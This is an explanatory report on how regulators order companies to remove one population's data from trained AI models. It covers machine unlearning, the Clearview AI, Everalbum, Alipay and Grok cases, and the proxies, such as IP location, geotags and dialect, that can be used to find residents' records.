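# Removing one population's data from a trained AI model when a regulator orders it

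## What it means to remove a population's data from a model

Removing a population's data from a trained AI model means changing or replacing the model so that the records of everyone in a legally defined group no longer affect its behavior. The group, or *target population*, might be the residents of a province. The demand usually comes from privacy law. Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation lets a person require a company to erase their data, and machine-learning researchers often take it to cover models trained on that data. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) notes that this reading is still open to debate. A research field called machine unlearning has developed around such requests.

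Much of that field started from the case of one person asking for their own records to be deleted. With an order about a population, nobody comes forward to identify the records. In December 2021, *Order P21-08* from the Information & Privacy Commissioner for BC required Clearview AI, a US company that sells face search to police, to make best efforts to delete images and face data it had collected from individuals in British Columbia without their consent. Clearview had already told the commissioner that a photograph alone does not show where the person in it lives.

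### How records become weights

A neural network is a long list of numbers, called *weights*, and a fixed procedure for combining them with an input to produce an output. Training sets the weights, which typically start out random. The training program runs a small batch of records through the network and measures how far the outputs are from the right answers, such as whose face a photo shows or which word comes next in a sentence. It then works out whether raising or lowering each weight slightly would reduce the error, moves every weight a little in that direction, and repeats the process with the next batch. When training ends, the company keeps the weights and can run the model without the records.

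A much smaller model shows why deleting the file is not enough. If five commuting times are 10, 20, 30, 40 and 100 minutes, the model could be their average, 40. Deleting the file leaves that average at 40. Removing the fifth commuter requires recalculating the average as (5 × 40 − 100) / 4 = 25. This works because an average is a sum divided by a count, so anyone who still has the fifth number can subtract it from the sum.

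A record's effect can't simply be subtracted from a neural network's weights. Each training step adjusts the weights based on where all the earlier steps left them, so a record used in the first hour affects every later adjustment, including those made from other people's records. Bogen and colleagues conclude that nobody can cleanly locate and delete one training example in a model's weights, as they could an entry in a database.

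Records also differ in how much they influence a model. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) describes a standard measure of this, the memorisation score: the probability that a model gets a record right if it was trained on that record, minus the probability if it wasn't. Atypical records tend to score high. For example, if someone has mislabelled a picture of a cat as "chair", a model will give that answer only if the picture was in its training data. The influence to remove therefore probably varies within a target population. A resident whose records resemble millions of others may have had almost no influence of their own, while one with a very unusual name may have had a good deal.

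### Four things an order may reach

The word "data" in a deletion order can refer to things that sit in quite different parts of a system.

| Target | Face-search system | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Stored records | Photographs, with page title and source link | Training documents |
| Data computed from the records | A vector (a list of numbers) for each face | Copies converted to numbers; any search index the product consults |
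| Weights | The network that turns a face into a vector | The network that predicts the next word |
| Outputs | Lists of matching photographs | Generated text |

The FTC, the US consumer-protection agency, treated several of these separately in its 2021 settlement with Everalbum, the developer of a photo-storage app. The company had to delete the photos and videos of users who had deactivated their accounts, the face vectors of users who had not expressly consented to them, and any face-recognition models it had developed with users' photos.

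Clearview's system shows that removing one target does little to the others. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint investigation of Clearview AI, Inc* (2021), a crawler collects photographs from public web pages, a neural network turns each face into a vector of 512 numbers, and a database stores the vectors. When a client uploads a picture, the network computes its vector and the system returns the stored images whose vectors match.

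If Clearview deletes only a resident's photographs, her vectors still match a new picture of her. If it deletes only the vectors, it can recompute them by running the photographs through the network. Deleting both removes her from search results, but the network is unchanged and will produce a usable vector from the next photograph of her that the crawler finds, as it would for any face, including faces it was not trained on. Retraining the network without her pictures does not delete the stored pictures. Vectors from two separately trained networks are normally not comparable, so after retraining the company would have to recompute its whole vector database, including her vectors.

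*Output suppression* alters the least. It blocks certain answers or search results without changing what the model has learned. In an Illinois lawsuit, Clearview reported that it had blocked photographs geolocated in that state from its search, though it still had the photographs. The Information & Privacy Commissioner for BC quotes the filing, in which the company also described measures to secure the Illinois information during the litigation.

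The people in a search database need not be the people whose pictures trained the network. In 2022 Clearview's chief executive told Biometric Update, for its article *Clearview patent on method for scaling biometric training dataset*, that the training set held 70 million images. The database had held more than three billion the year before, so at most about 2 percent of it can have been used for training. Biometric Update also reports that Clearview's agreement that year with the ACLU, a civil-liberties organisation, applies to sales of the service with its image database but not to the training data. The chief executive maintained that the training sets contain no personally identifiable information, which is hard to reconcile with a method that groups photographs by whose face they show. The British Columbia order lists images and "biometric facial arrays", its term for the vectors, but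 not the weights. As the order is worded, a company could delete everything listed and keep using the same network.

A language model can keep answering questions after a company deletes its entire training corpus. It may even reproduce some of the deleted text, since models memorise a portion of their training data almost exactly, as Bogen and colleagues note. They also note that training a new model without a particular web domain guarantees that nothing from that domain affected the weights, but the model can still write things that resemble the domain's content. Similarly, an image model trained without any copyrighted pictures of Spiderman may still draw something like him. A model trained without any posts from a province's residents could still imitate the local dialect by learning it from the posts of people who grew up there and moved away. A filter can stop some of these outputs,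 but Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, do not count filtering as unlearning because it leaves the model's weights unchanged.

### Exact and approximate unlearning

Call the full set of training records D. The records to be removed are the *forget set*, F, and those that stay, D∖F ("D without F"), are the *retain set*. *Unlearning* means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if the forget set had played no part in training. The standard of comparison is a model trained from scratch on the retain set alone, the *retrained reference*. *Exact unlearning*, in the form that Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Unlearn*, give it, requires that

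P( U(D, F, A(D)) ) = P( A(D∖F) )

- A is the training procedure, so A(D) is the model the company has now and A(D∖F) is the retrained reference.
- U is the unlearning procedure. Its inputs are the full data, the forget set and the current model, and its output is a new model.
- P( ) is the probability distribution over all the models that a procedure might produce.

The equality uses probabilities, written P, because training is partly random. Triantafillou and colleagues cite the starting values of the weights and the order of the batches as sources of this randomness. With a different random seed, the same procedure on the same data produces slightly different weights. The equality therefore requires unlearning to be exactly as likely as retraining to produce any given kind of model, since retraining doesn't produce one fixed set of weights that unlearning could match.

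Exactness is a property of the unlearning procedure, so a regulator cannot confirm it from one set of weights alone. The weights can still be strong evidence against a claim of exactness, for instance if the model reproduces a long passage that occurs only in the forget set. The procedure U also takes the forget set F as an input, so a company that deletes the stored records before repairing the weights may destroy data it needs for the repair.

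Yoon and colleagues describe exact unlearning as rarely attainable for large models. *Approximate unlearning* aims only to come close to the retrained reference. One common way to define "close" uses two small numbers, ε and δ. For every set T of possible models,

Pr[unlearned model in T] ≤ e^ε × Pr[retrained model in T] + δ

and the same must hold with the two models swapped. Say that 1 percent of retrained references would complete a certain resident's street address from her name. With ε = 0.1 and a negligible δ, at most about 1.1 percent of unlearned models may do so. With ε = 3 the ceiling is about 20 percent, so a promise of "(ε, δ)-unlearning" means little until someone gives the values. Setting both to zero gives exact unlearning again, as *Towards a Real-World Aligned Benchmark for Unlearning in Recommender Systems* (2025) notes.

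Closeness can also mean different things. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of verification methods, separates methods that approximate the retrained reference's weights from methods that approximate its behaviour on inputs related to the forget set. Many methods called approximate unlearning have no proven bound on either kind of closeness. Bogen and colleagues add that nearly all existing proofs concern models that pick from a fixed list of answers, and that these proofs do not carry over directly to models that generate text or images.

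None of these definitions requires the model to fail on the people whose records were removed. Triantafillou and colleagues illustrate this with a model that classifies shapes, where the forget set contains two circles and a star. A model retrained without them still classifies the circles correctly because many other circles remain in the training data, but it misclassifies the star because few other stars remain. A face network retrained without a province's residents would presumably still work on most of them, because many similar faces would remain in its training data.

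Researchers define "machine unlearning" differently, which matters to anyone reading a supplier's assurances. Yoon and colleagues want to reserve the term for removing the influence of a precisely listed set of records, called the forget set, with the result measured against retraining. Triantafillou and colleagues call that "untraining". They would use "unlearning" for removing the influence of every record of a certain kind, with the listed records serving only as samples. The two aims are the same when the list is complete. An order covering all residents of a province applies to the complete set, but the company will have only the list it manages to draw up, which may leave some residents out.

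### Why a legal attribute makes an awkward forget set

A person is a resident of the place where they have their home. Residency differs from location, which is where a person was at some moment, and from citizenship, which is membership of a state. A tourist on a Vancouver beach is located in British Columbia but resides elsewhere. A Vancouver student on a term abroad in Boston may well still be a British Columbia resident, though every recent picture of her was taken in Massachusetts. Citizenship is an even worse guide to residency, since many residents of the province hold foreign passports and most Canadian citizens live in other provinces.

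Orders do not always specify one of these. The operative terms of the British Columbia order cover data collected from "individuals in British Columbia", while its reasoning refers to information originating from the province "and its residents". Clearview argued on appeal that "individuals", as opposed to "residents", was too vague to enforce. The Court of Appeal for British Columbia, in *Clearview AI Inc. v. British Columbia (Information and Privacy Commissioner)* (2026), rejected the argument without settling on either word. It held that a "best efforts" order could reasonably leave Clearview to satisfy the commissioner about what it could do. Location is also ambiguous, because a person may have been in one place when a friend took the photograph, in another when the friend posted it, and in a third when the crawler copied it. The court described Clearview's technology as "completely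 indifferent to location".

Residency also changes. If an order covers everyone who lives in the province on the day it takes effect, someone who moved there last month could have ten years of photographs from elsewhere in the forget set, while someone who left last month could have ten years of photographs from the province left out. A different cut-off, such as the day the company collected each record, would produce a different forget set from the same files.

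Another difficulty is that the law protects people, but F is a set of records, and one record can concern several people. MediaPost's *Everalbum Will Delete Facial Recognition Data To Settle FTC Complaint* reports that Everalbum's app told users that by turning on face recognition they were confirming "the approval of everyone featured" in their photos. A wedding photograph may show one resident and nine guests from elsewhere. Deleting it removes the nine guests as well. Cropping the resident out keeps them, but the remaining data are then no longer D∖F, because they include an edited record that was never in D, and the retrained reference has to be a model trained on the edited version. Removing one participant from an email thread is much harder than cropping out a face when the other messages quote and answer her.

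### A worked example

Suppose a company has trained a model on 100 million records, a mixture of photographs and text from public web pages. A regulator orders the company to remove the data of everyone who lived in one territory on a specified date. A record belongs in the forget set if it concerns at least one of those residents, even if it also concerns other people. The forget set then contains 2 million records, and the remaining 98 million form the retain set.

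The company does not know the figure of 2 million because its files have no field for residency. For each record, they hold the content, a page title, a source link, and sometimes a description or a place. The company therefore cannot yet list the records in F, which it needs to run an unlearning procedure and to train the reference model that would show whether the procedure had worked.

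## What regulators have ordered and how companies have answered

Before that company searches its files, it has to read the order closely, because the wording determines whose data the order covers, which of the four targets the company must remove (stored records, data computed from them, model weights or outputs), how hard it must try, and who decides whether it has done enough.

Regulators pursuing Clearview for the same conduct have differed in how they describe the people their orders cover. The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO, 2022) ordered the company to delete the data of "UK residents", while the British Columbia order covers "individuals in British Columbia". SecurityWeek describes a French order of December 2021 as covering French citizens' data, but the French regulator's own notice concerned people on French territory. A company relying on SecurityWeek's description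 would miss a Brazilian living in Lyon and delete the pictures of a French citizen living in Montreal.

The level of effort an order requires matters just as much when the records don't show who belongs to the population. Suppose that, in the worked example, geotags and page titles lead the company to 600,000 of the 2 million records. If the order simply requires deletion, the company is in breach because it missed the other 1.4 million. If the order requires best efforts, the company may have complied, provided it could not have found more. That judgement may fall to the regulator, a court or, at first, the executive who signs a statement that the work is done.

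### The British Columbia case against Clearview

The privacy commissioners of British Columbia, Alberta, Québec and Canada began a joint investigation of Clearview in early 2020, after press reports that it was marketing face search to Canadian clients. Clearview left the Canadian market that summer. In February 2021 the commissioners reported that it had broken privacy law in all four jurisdictions by collecting images of people's faces without consent and for a purpose unrelated to why people had posted them. They recommended that Clearview stop serving Canadian clients, stop collecting images and face vectors from individuals in Canada, and delete those it held.

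Clearview had tried to prevent that report by suggesting that the commissioners suspend the investigation and by offering to try to limit its use of images it could identify as Canadian. It made the offer "on a best efforts and without prejudice basis", meaning without conceding any legal duty. The joint report, which the Information & Privacy Commissioner for BC made part of the later order, records the offer. In May 2021 Clearview called the recommendations on collection and deletion "impossible to execute", because a photograph alone does not show where someone lives. The two positions are compatible, since a company may be able to identify some Canadian pictures but not others.

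That September the commissioner asked why Clearview could not take the same steps for British Columbia that it had told an Illinois court it was taking in that state. Clearview replied that what the commissioners wanted "simply cannot be done", and that in Illinois it had relied on "very rough proxies" such as photo metadata or the word "Chicago". The commissioner called this a bare assertion and concluded that Clearview could "severely limit if not eliminate" its use of British Columbians' data. The evidence supports "limit" better than "eliminate", because the passages he quoted from the Illinois filing list the company's filters but give no figure for how many residents' pictures they caught. A photograph without metadata, on a page that names no place, could pass through all of them.

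The commissioner issued the order on 14 December 2021. It bars Clearview outright from offering the service to clients in British Columbia, but requires only "best efforts" on the other two terms, collection and deletion. The deletion term covers images and face vectors. It does not cover the model weights, or the page titles and source links that Clearview stores with each picture, though a title may well contain the person's name. Clearview had six weeks to supply written evidence of compliance. The commissioner set the safeguards Clearview already had for Illinois as a minimum, but he did so in his reasons, not in the terms of the order.

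Clearview instead went to the British Columbia Supreme Court, which dismissed its challenge in December 2024 and found the "best efforts" standard enforceable, according to Lexpert's *BC Supreme Court orders Clearview AI to stop collecting images of individuals*. The Court of Appeal for British Columbia unanimously dismissed Clearview's appeal on 18 February 2026 (2026 BCCA 67).

The claim of impossibility weakened Clearview's case on jurisdiction. British Columbia's privacy law can apply to an outside company only if the company has a "real and substantial" connection to the province. Clearview argued that it had none once it stopped selling there, because its crawler collects pictures without regard to place and picks up British Columbians only incidentally. The court concluded instead that if Clearview could not exclude the province from its crawling, then access to the province, like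 access to everywhere else, was essential to a business that had gathered 30 billion images by 2023. Clearview also warned that a single photograph of one person in British Columbia would now bring any company under the province's law. The court answered that the case concerned systematic collection on a global scale.

Clearview had two complaints about the order's precision. The commissioner had neither ordered the Illinois measures nor confirmed that they would be enough, and he had written "individuals" instead of "residents". The court dealt with both in paragraphs 104 to 107 of the judgment:

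- Regulators routinely order organisations to use best efforts to correct privacy breaches, because the phrase lets them fit the remedy to the organisation and the problem.
- The Supreme Court of Canada endorsed the phrase for constitutional remedies in *Doucet-Boudreau v. Nova Scotia* (2003), as allowing flexibility and respecting the separate roles of courts and governments.
- The precedent Clearview relied on concerned an interim order to preserve property under a civil forfeiture law. That order did not use the phrase "best efforts", and nobody had opposed the appeal.
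- Clearview never explained why it could not take similar steps for British Columbia. The commissioner could therefore reasonably require it to engage with him and satisfy him about what it could do.

The court seems to have given Clearview's silence great weight. Under the judgment, a company could still show that a particular search would fail, but it would presumably need to describe its data fields and report what happened when it tried the search.

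The court was reviewing whether the commissioner's choice was reasonable, so it did not decide which searches count as best efforts. The phrase can set a high standard in contract law. In *Atmospheric Diving Systems v. International Hard Suits* (1994), the British Columbia Supreme Court held that it means taking all reasonable steps in good faith and "leaving no stone unturned". The Court of Appeal did not mention that case, and a privacy commissioner might accept less.

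Clearview's complaint about vagueness is partly justified. A company could run every search it can think of and still not know whether it has complied until the commissioner tells it. But a regulator who wrote a fixed list of searches would need to know the company's systems in detail, and the list would go out of date as soon as the company found a better way to locate photographs. The "best efforts" standard instead makes the company responsible for finding the methods, since it has the data.

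Alberta's commissioner worded her order differently, but its effect was much the same. She told Clearview to delete the images outright but gave it 50 days to report on its "good faith steps", according to her office's *Announcement* (OIPC AB). Clearview argued in court that it could not tell which images came from Alberta. The judge did not accept this as a valid reason, according to The Canadian Press's *Alberta's personal information protection law ruled partly unconstitutional* (2025). He upheld the order but struck down part of the statute.

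None of these rulings has yet led to a public account of what Clearview deleted. In April 2026 the company applied to the Supreme Court of Canada for permission to appeal the British Columbia judgment. By early June, the docket for *Clearview AI Inc. v. Information and Privacy Commissioner for British Columbia* (2026) showed that both sides had completed their arguments and the court had not ruled.

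The UK case has moved no faster towards testing deletion. A tribunal decided in 2023 that the regulator had no jurisdiction over Clearview. In October 2025 a higher tribunal reversed most of that decision and sent the substance of the case back to the lower tribunal (ICO, *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc*, 2025). Clearview appealed, and the Court of Appeal of England and Wales opened a three-day hearing on 19 October 2026. *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) lists the questions before the court, all of which concern jurisdiction: whether Clearview itself monitors people's behavior, whether its work relates to monitoring by its clients, and whether serving foreign states takes that work outside UK law.

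In that appeal, Clearview has also argued that a deletion order could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*). In British Columbia, it had speculated that people in the province probably made up a minuscule share of its database. The UK has many more residents, but they are still a small fraction of the world's population, so losing only their pictures would hardly end the business. The argument makes more sense if Clearview thinks it could be sure of removing UK residents' pictures only by deleting those of many other people too.

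### What Clearview did for Illinois

The measures that the British Columbia commissioner wanted Clearview to copy came from the company's 2020 filing in *Mutnick v. Clearview AI*, an Illinois lawsuit. The ACLU's *Settlement Agreement & Release* with Clearview ended a separate case under Illinois's biometric privacy law in May 2022. The filing and the settlement both include filters and an opt-out, but their terms differ.

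| | 2020 filing | 2022 settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs already in the database | Clearview blocks searches of those geolocated in Illinois | For five years, Clearview filters out those with a geotag or other metadata placing them in Illinois |
| New photographs | Clearview makes no vectors from images with Illinois metadata, on servers with Illinois IP addresses, or at web addresses containing words such as "Chicago" | Clearview tries to avoid collecting pictures of residents who have opted out |
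| Pictures that clients upload | Clearview runs no search if the metadata point to Illinois | No equivalent term |
| Opt-out | Clearview will offer one to residents | A resident submits a photograph, and Clearview blocks search results showing that person |
| Existing vectors | Clearview blocks access to Illinois information during the litigation | Clearview deletes its old vectors but may re-create them |

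The Court of Appeal for British Columbia, in its summary of the filing, refers to the facial data of "Illinois residents". The filters in the filing select by place, so they would miss a passport-style portrait of a lifelong Chicago resident if it had no metadata. Only the opt-out is based on residency, and the settlement gives no method for checking that a person lives in Illinois.

The opt-out avoids the problem of finding people because the resident comes forward, but she has to give Clearview another photograph. To keep her out of later collection, Clearview in practice has to keep a vector of her face for as long as it honours her request, so that it can compare new pictures with it. The agreement allows Clearview to use the photograph and vector only for the opt-out and for disclosure duties in lawsuits. Clearview also agreed to spend $50,000 on online advertisements telling Illinois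 residents about the form.

As written, the clause about old vectors goes further than the opt-out. Clearview must delete every face vector that existed before it stopped selling access to private customers, wherever the person lives. But it may recreate the vectors whenever it operates under an exemption in the Illinois law, and it states in the agreement that it already operates under one. The plaintiffs acknowledge that Clearview "will re-create or already has recreated" them. Clearview can do this because the clause lets it keep the photographs, and a client would see no difference. The clause's purpose was probably legal, since it separates vectors made while Clearview sold to private companies from vectors made under the exemption. One of Clearview's lawyers told SecurityWeek that the settlement required no "material change" to the company's business model.

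The Illinois court keeps authority over the settlement, but only Clearview and the organisations that sued can enforce it. An Illinois resident who still finds her picture in the search results cannot use the settlement to go to court.

### Orders to destroy a model

The orders against Clearview concerned its database. In May 2021 the FTC finalized an order against Everalbum that also covered its models. According to the agency's complaint, Everalbum had taken millions of face images from users' photos and combined them with public datasets to train face recognition. The order required the company to delete any model or algorithm developed "in whole or in part" with biometric information from the app's users. Under that wording, no one had to measure how much the users' photos had contributed, and the company would have had to delete the resulting model even if public datasets had supplied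 99 percent of the images.

The FTC order was also stricter about proof than the British Columbia one. Everalbum had 90 days to delete the models and had to confirm the deletion in a written statement sworn under penalty of perjury. A "best efforts" standard would have made little sense here, because a company can normally list the models it has trained, and it can delete a whole model without finding any person's records inside it.

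From May 2018, Everalbum's app let people in Illinois, Texas, Washington state and the European Union choose whether to turn on face recognition, while the feature ran automatically for everyone else until April 2019. A service with user accounts can therefore apply different rules by location, although it may still not know where the other people in a user's photos live. The FTC's order covered users of the app generally, regardless of location.

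In January 2025, South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission ordered the Chinese payment company Alipay to destroy a model that scored how likely a customer was to lack the money for a payment. Kakao Pay, a Korean payment service, had sent Alipay data on about 40 million users without their consent, and Alipay used such data to build the model. Apple used the scores when it bundled several small purchases into one charge, but the data also covered users who did not pay Apple through Kakao Pay. The commission fined both Kakao Pay and Apple.

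The commission based its remedy on how the model was built, since a scoring model of this kind may never reproduce a user's data. Kakao Pay had handed over data on all its users without their consent, so removing those records would leave no Kakao Pay data to retrain on. Removing one population's data from a model that the company keeps is much harder, and neither the Korean commission nor the FTC asked for it.

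The FTC's orders are therefore limited as precedents for a province. In the worked example, the territory's residents appear in 2 million of 100 million records, so a similar order would destroy a model trained mostly on data from people the regulator does not protect. It would certainly remove the residents' influence, including that of residents the company could never have found. But it would also take away a product used by people elsewhere, and an appeal court might well ask whether a lesser measure would have worked.

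### Grok and the European opinion

In August 2024 Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises X on behalf of EU regulators, asked the Irish High Court to stop the company from using people's public posts to train its AI chatbot, Grok. X agreed to suspend this use while the case was pending. The agreement covered personal data in public posts by users in the EU and the wider European Economic Area that X had processed between 7 May and 1 August 2024, according to the Data Protection Commission's *The DPC welcomes X's agreement to suspend its processing of personal data* (2024). On 4 September X made the agreement permanent and the court struck out the case.

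This group's data is easier to identify than that of Clearview's group, because X has accounts for these users and knows when they posted. But "X's EU/EEA users" refers to the people who wrote the posts, so the undertaking would not cover a post by a user in Texas about her cousin in Cork, even though it contains an EU resident's data.

The undertaking came too late to keep all the posts out of training. X had begun processing them months before it introduced protective measures, which did not reach all users at once. Ms Justice Reynolds observed that data collected in the meantime was "now being used to train" Grok (Data Protection Commission, 2024). Neither of the commission's announcements sets out any duty to delete, retrain or alter a model. In *X suspends personal data training of AI chatbot Grok*, the law firm RPC understands that X must delete the posts but not the models trained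 on them. RPC adds that when TechCrunch asked about this, the regulator did not comment on what Grok had already learned. In a separate complaint, the Italian lawyer Marco Scialdone demanded that X retrain or delete the model.

RPC called the gap in this undertaking a potential loophole, but European law as a whole turned out to be stricter. On the day the Irish case ended, the commission asked the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, to what extent personal data is still being processed once a model exists. The board replied that December in Opinion 28/2024. The opinion guides national regulators but does not order any particular company to do anything.

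The board said that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. It counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting personal data about people in the training set and the likelihood of getting such data through ordinary queries are both insignificant, considering all the means someone is reasonably likely to use. A regulator must assess this case by case.

Where training broke the law, the opinion lists measures that a national regulator may impose:

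- a fine;
- a temporary limit on processing;
- erasure of the part of the dataset that the company processed unlawfully;
- where erasing only that part is not possible, erasure of the whole dataset, the model, or both.

Any measure must be appropriate, necessary and proportionate. When judging proportionality, the regulator may consider what the company can do to put things right, and the opinion gives retraining as an example. A company that can list the residents' records and offers to retrain without them has a good argument against losing the model. That argument is weaker if the company says it cannot tell residents' records from others, because the harsher measures are for cases where partial erasure is not possible. Clearview had a similar problem over jurisdiction in British Columbia. Some companies reportedly cannot separate EU data from other data, and the privacy group noyb argues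 that a model trained on such a mixture must be deleted entirely.

Erasing part of the dataset does not change the trained weights. The board dealt with this partly through its test for anonymity. If a company trained a model unlawfully but then made it anonymous, the GDPR no longer applies to running it, provided that running it involves no further processing of personal data. This condition is weaker than unlearning, because a language model might never reveal a fact about any resident and still have learned part of its fluency in the local dialect from their posts. Such a model could meet the board's test without behaving like the retrained reference. A regulator who wants to remove the residents' influence as well as their identifiable data would have to write that into the order.

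In April 2025 the Irish commission opened a formal inquiry into X's use of publicly accessible posts by EU and EEA users to train Grok's language models. Through the inquiry, the commission can decide whether that training was lawful and, if it was not, what should happen to the resulting models. The commission's latest statement on model training, from 4 December 2026, contains no finding from the inquiry and no mention of Grok.

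### Commitments made before training

The Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools and AI model training* (December 2026) deals with data that companies have not yet used. Several technology companies had planned to train models on email and direct messages that their AI agents could read once a user connected an account. According to the statement, they committed not to do so after talks with the commission, which holds that training on private communications breaches the GDPR. Several companies also made commitments about health data and other categories that the law specially protects, and talks on those continue.

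The case for settling this before training is strongest for people who never used the agent. Someone who emails a friend is unlikely to know that the friend has connected an agent to the inbox. She may have no account with the AI company, which makes it hard for her to opt out or for the company to find her messages in a training set later. The company wouldn't need to find them if it never trained on the inbox.

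Such a commitment is also easier to carry out than an order to delete one province's data, because a company can exclude everything that arrives through an email connection without finding out where any sender lives. Compliance is harder to check. The commission did not name the companies or explain how it would inspect their training data, though it promised to work to ensure that they keep their commitments and to take further action where necessary.

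## Finding the records of people whose residence was never recorded

The company in the worked example has no field for residency in its files, so it has to search for residents' records using *proxies*, which are recorded features, such as a geotag or a language, that help it guess residency. *Recall* and *precision* measure how well the search works. Recall is the share of residents' records that the search finds, and precision is the share of the records it finds that concern residents. A search that flagged all 100 million records would have perfect recall but a precision of 2 percent.

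Most proxies for residence record where a phone, a camera or a web server was at some moment, and the company has to work out from that where someone lives.

### Account country and IP address

The search is easiest to start on a platform with user accounts, because many users state a home region in their profile. This is the closest proxy for residence, but it may be out of date or as broad as "Canada". *A Guide to Using Social Media as a Geospatial Lens* (2026) describes profile locations as covering more users than geotags do, but with less detail.

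The platform also sees an IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection, each time someone logs in. Commercial databases convert these addresses into places. Nabi, Bliton and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Prefix*, checked four such databases against 37,302 observations from network probes and schools whose locations they knew. Each database put fewer than 1 percent of the observations in the wrong country. Across the databases, the median error ranged from 3 to 16 km on fixed networks, such as home broadband, and from 179 to 207 km on mobile networks.

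The mobile errors are large partly because a database gives one location to a whole range of addresses, and about 70 percent of the mobile ranges covered places more than 100 km apart. Errors of that size may not matter much for an order about a country, but they do for an order about a province. Ottawa is in Ontario, across a river from Québec, so even a fixed-line error of a few kilometres can put someone in the wrong province. The databases were also less accurate in Africa, where they were off by more than 100 km for 66 to 72 percent of observations, compared with 8 to 22 percent in the Americas.

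These figures probably overstate the databases' accuracy for a platform, which can't leave out users on shared connections or VPNs (services that route a user's traffic through a server somewhere else). The researchers tried to exclude both by leaving out addresses that appeared in more than one place.

In November 2025 X began to show a location for every account, and its head of product claimed the tool was "nearly 99.9% accurate". Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien (2025), in *'Based in Russia'*, report that X first listed the account of their outlet, Euronews, in the United States and a few days later in France. X also placed several Russian war bloggers in Ireland, possibly because they used VPNs, although they seemed to be posting from Russia. X has not published its method, so nobody outside the company can test the 99.9% figure.

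Even a correct IP location only shows where someone connected. A year of evening log-ins from the same broadband line in Victoria is good evidence that a person lives there, but a single log-in from a hotel is almost no evidence of residence. A platform should therefore use the whole log-in history if it still has it. A company that copied its records from public web pages has no log-ins, and the only IP address it can look up is usually that of the server hosting the page. That server may well be in another country, as when a photographer in Vancouver rents one in Virginia.

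### Geotags and file metadata

A phone can write GPS coordinates, the date and the camera model into each photo's file, in a format called EXIF. The coordinates are usually precise, but most records don't have them. *A Guide to Using Social Media as a Geospatial Lens* notes that geotagged posts are rare on most platforms, and in one archive of 3.1 billion tweets, fewer than 3 percent had a geotag.

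Many platforms strip location metadata from photographs when users upload them. According to *Image-Based Geolocation Using Large Vision-Language Models* (2024), Facebook and Instagram remove it from the picture but keep it in a separate database. Meta may therefore be able to search for these pictures by coordinates, while a company that scraped them from Instagram cannot. A regulator who is told that photographs have no location data should ask whether the company removed the data and kept a copy.

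Some scraped images keep their metadata. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025), an audit of a web-scraped image dataset called CommonPool, counted 102,000 images with a GPS field. Only 28.6 percent of those fields pointed to a precise location, which would be about 29,000 images. About 6 percent of the precisely located images also had someone's full name in the metadata.

A geotag shows where the camera was, so a search for tags in British Columbia finds tourists and misses residents' holiday pictures. If an account has many posts, a company can do better by using the place tagged most often. *Not in My Backyard* (2025), a study of attitudes to homelessness, uses this method for X users who have not stated where they live, and rates it the most reliable of three signals from their posts. It ranks the profile locations of people the user mentions or replies to second, and places named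 in the text last, because people often write about places where they don't live. The most frequent geotag can still be misleading, for instance if someone posts mainly from work and commutes across a border.

### Language, dialect and place names

Language can identify some populations well. For example, most people who write in Icelandic probably live in Iceland. But language is nearly useless for distinguishing residents of British Columbia from residents of Ontario or Ohio.

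Models are not yet good at using dialect to make finer distinctions. *DialectLLM* (2026) tests a small language model on real speech and writing from several English-speaking countries. After special training, the model recognised American English 76.6 percent of the time in one version of the test, but Irish English only 29.2 percent. It often confused Irish with Scottish English because speakers of both use the word "wee". Dialects within one country are presumably even harder to tell apart. Dialect also reflects where a person grew up, so someone who moved from Glasgow to Vancouver twenty years ago may still write like a Glaswegian.

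Some classifiers that appear to detect dialect rely on other clues. *Language, Place, and Social Media* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which Dunn and Wong trained classifiers to distinguish tweets from Australia, Canada, Ireland and New Zealand. The strongest predictors were mainly names of places, organisations and public figures, such as "canada" and "trudeau". A search built on such words would flag an American journalist who covers Canadian politics and miss a Canadian who posts only about knitting.

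*The Illinois Social Attitudes Aggregate Corpus (ISAAC)* (Hemmatian, Hadjarab and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest published test of what a province would need. The researchers collected 527 million Reddit posts and estimated where each poster lived. They first used a program to find users who had stated their location in a post. They checked 51 of the program's US state identifications, and 46 were correct. They then trained a model on these users and tested it on others who had stated a location.

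The model could tell US users from everyone else 91.5 percent of the time, and it named the right US state for 75.4 percent. The researchers then deleted the names of cities, states and countries from the test users' posts, to imitate people who never mention where they live. Accuracy on states fell to 47.6 percent, but the model could still tell US users from others almost as well. In the full collection, the researchers assigned a state only where the evidence was clear, which was the case for about 5 percent of the 30 million authors. Anyone using those labels to find the residents of one state would miss most of them.

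### Guesses from images and post histories

A photograph without metadata may still show a street sign, a type of tree or a style of house. *Where or Who?* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models can locate street-level pictures from such clues. The general-purpose models Gemini-3.8-Flash and GPT-6.1-Sol named the right country for 66.4 and 57.9 percent of the pictures, respectively.

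The best specialised system scored 73.6 percent on the standard version of the test, partly because it recognised photographers. Almost all the test pictures came from people whose other pictures were in its training data. When no photographer appeared in both the training and test data, the country accuracy of three specialised methods fell by 27 to 39 percentage points. The best system's accuracy on regions within a country, which is closer to what a province needs, fell from 41 to 10 percent.

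Recognising the photographer is a flaw in a geography test, but it could help a company find residents' records. If one picture from an account shows a kitchen in Kelowna, the account's other pictures are more likely to belong to a resident too. However, the photographer is often not the person in the picture, and a portrait against a white wall has no scenery to show where it was taken.

Language models can also guess where people live from what they have posted. *GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) compared several systems that do this, all built on GPT-4o. One of them guessed current location correctly for about 94 percent of a set of invented users. However, the researchers also accepted guesses that were right at a coarser level, so "Canada" may have counted as correct for someone in Vancouver, which makes the figure less useful for a provincial order. They used real Reddit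 histories only to test guesses about age and sex.

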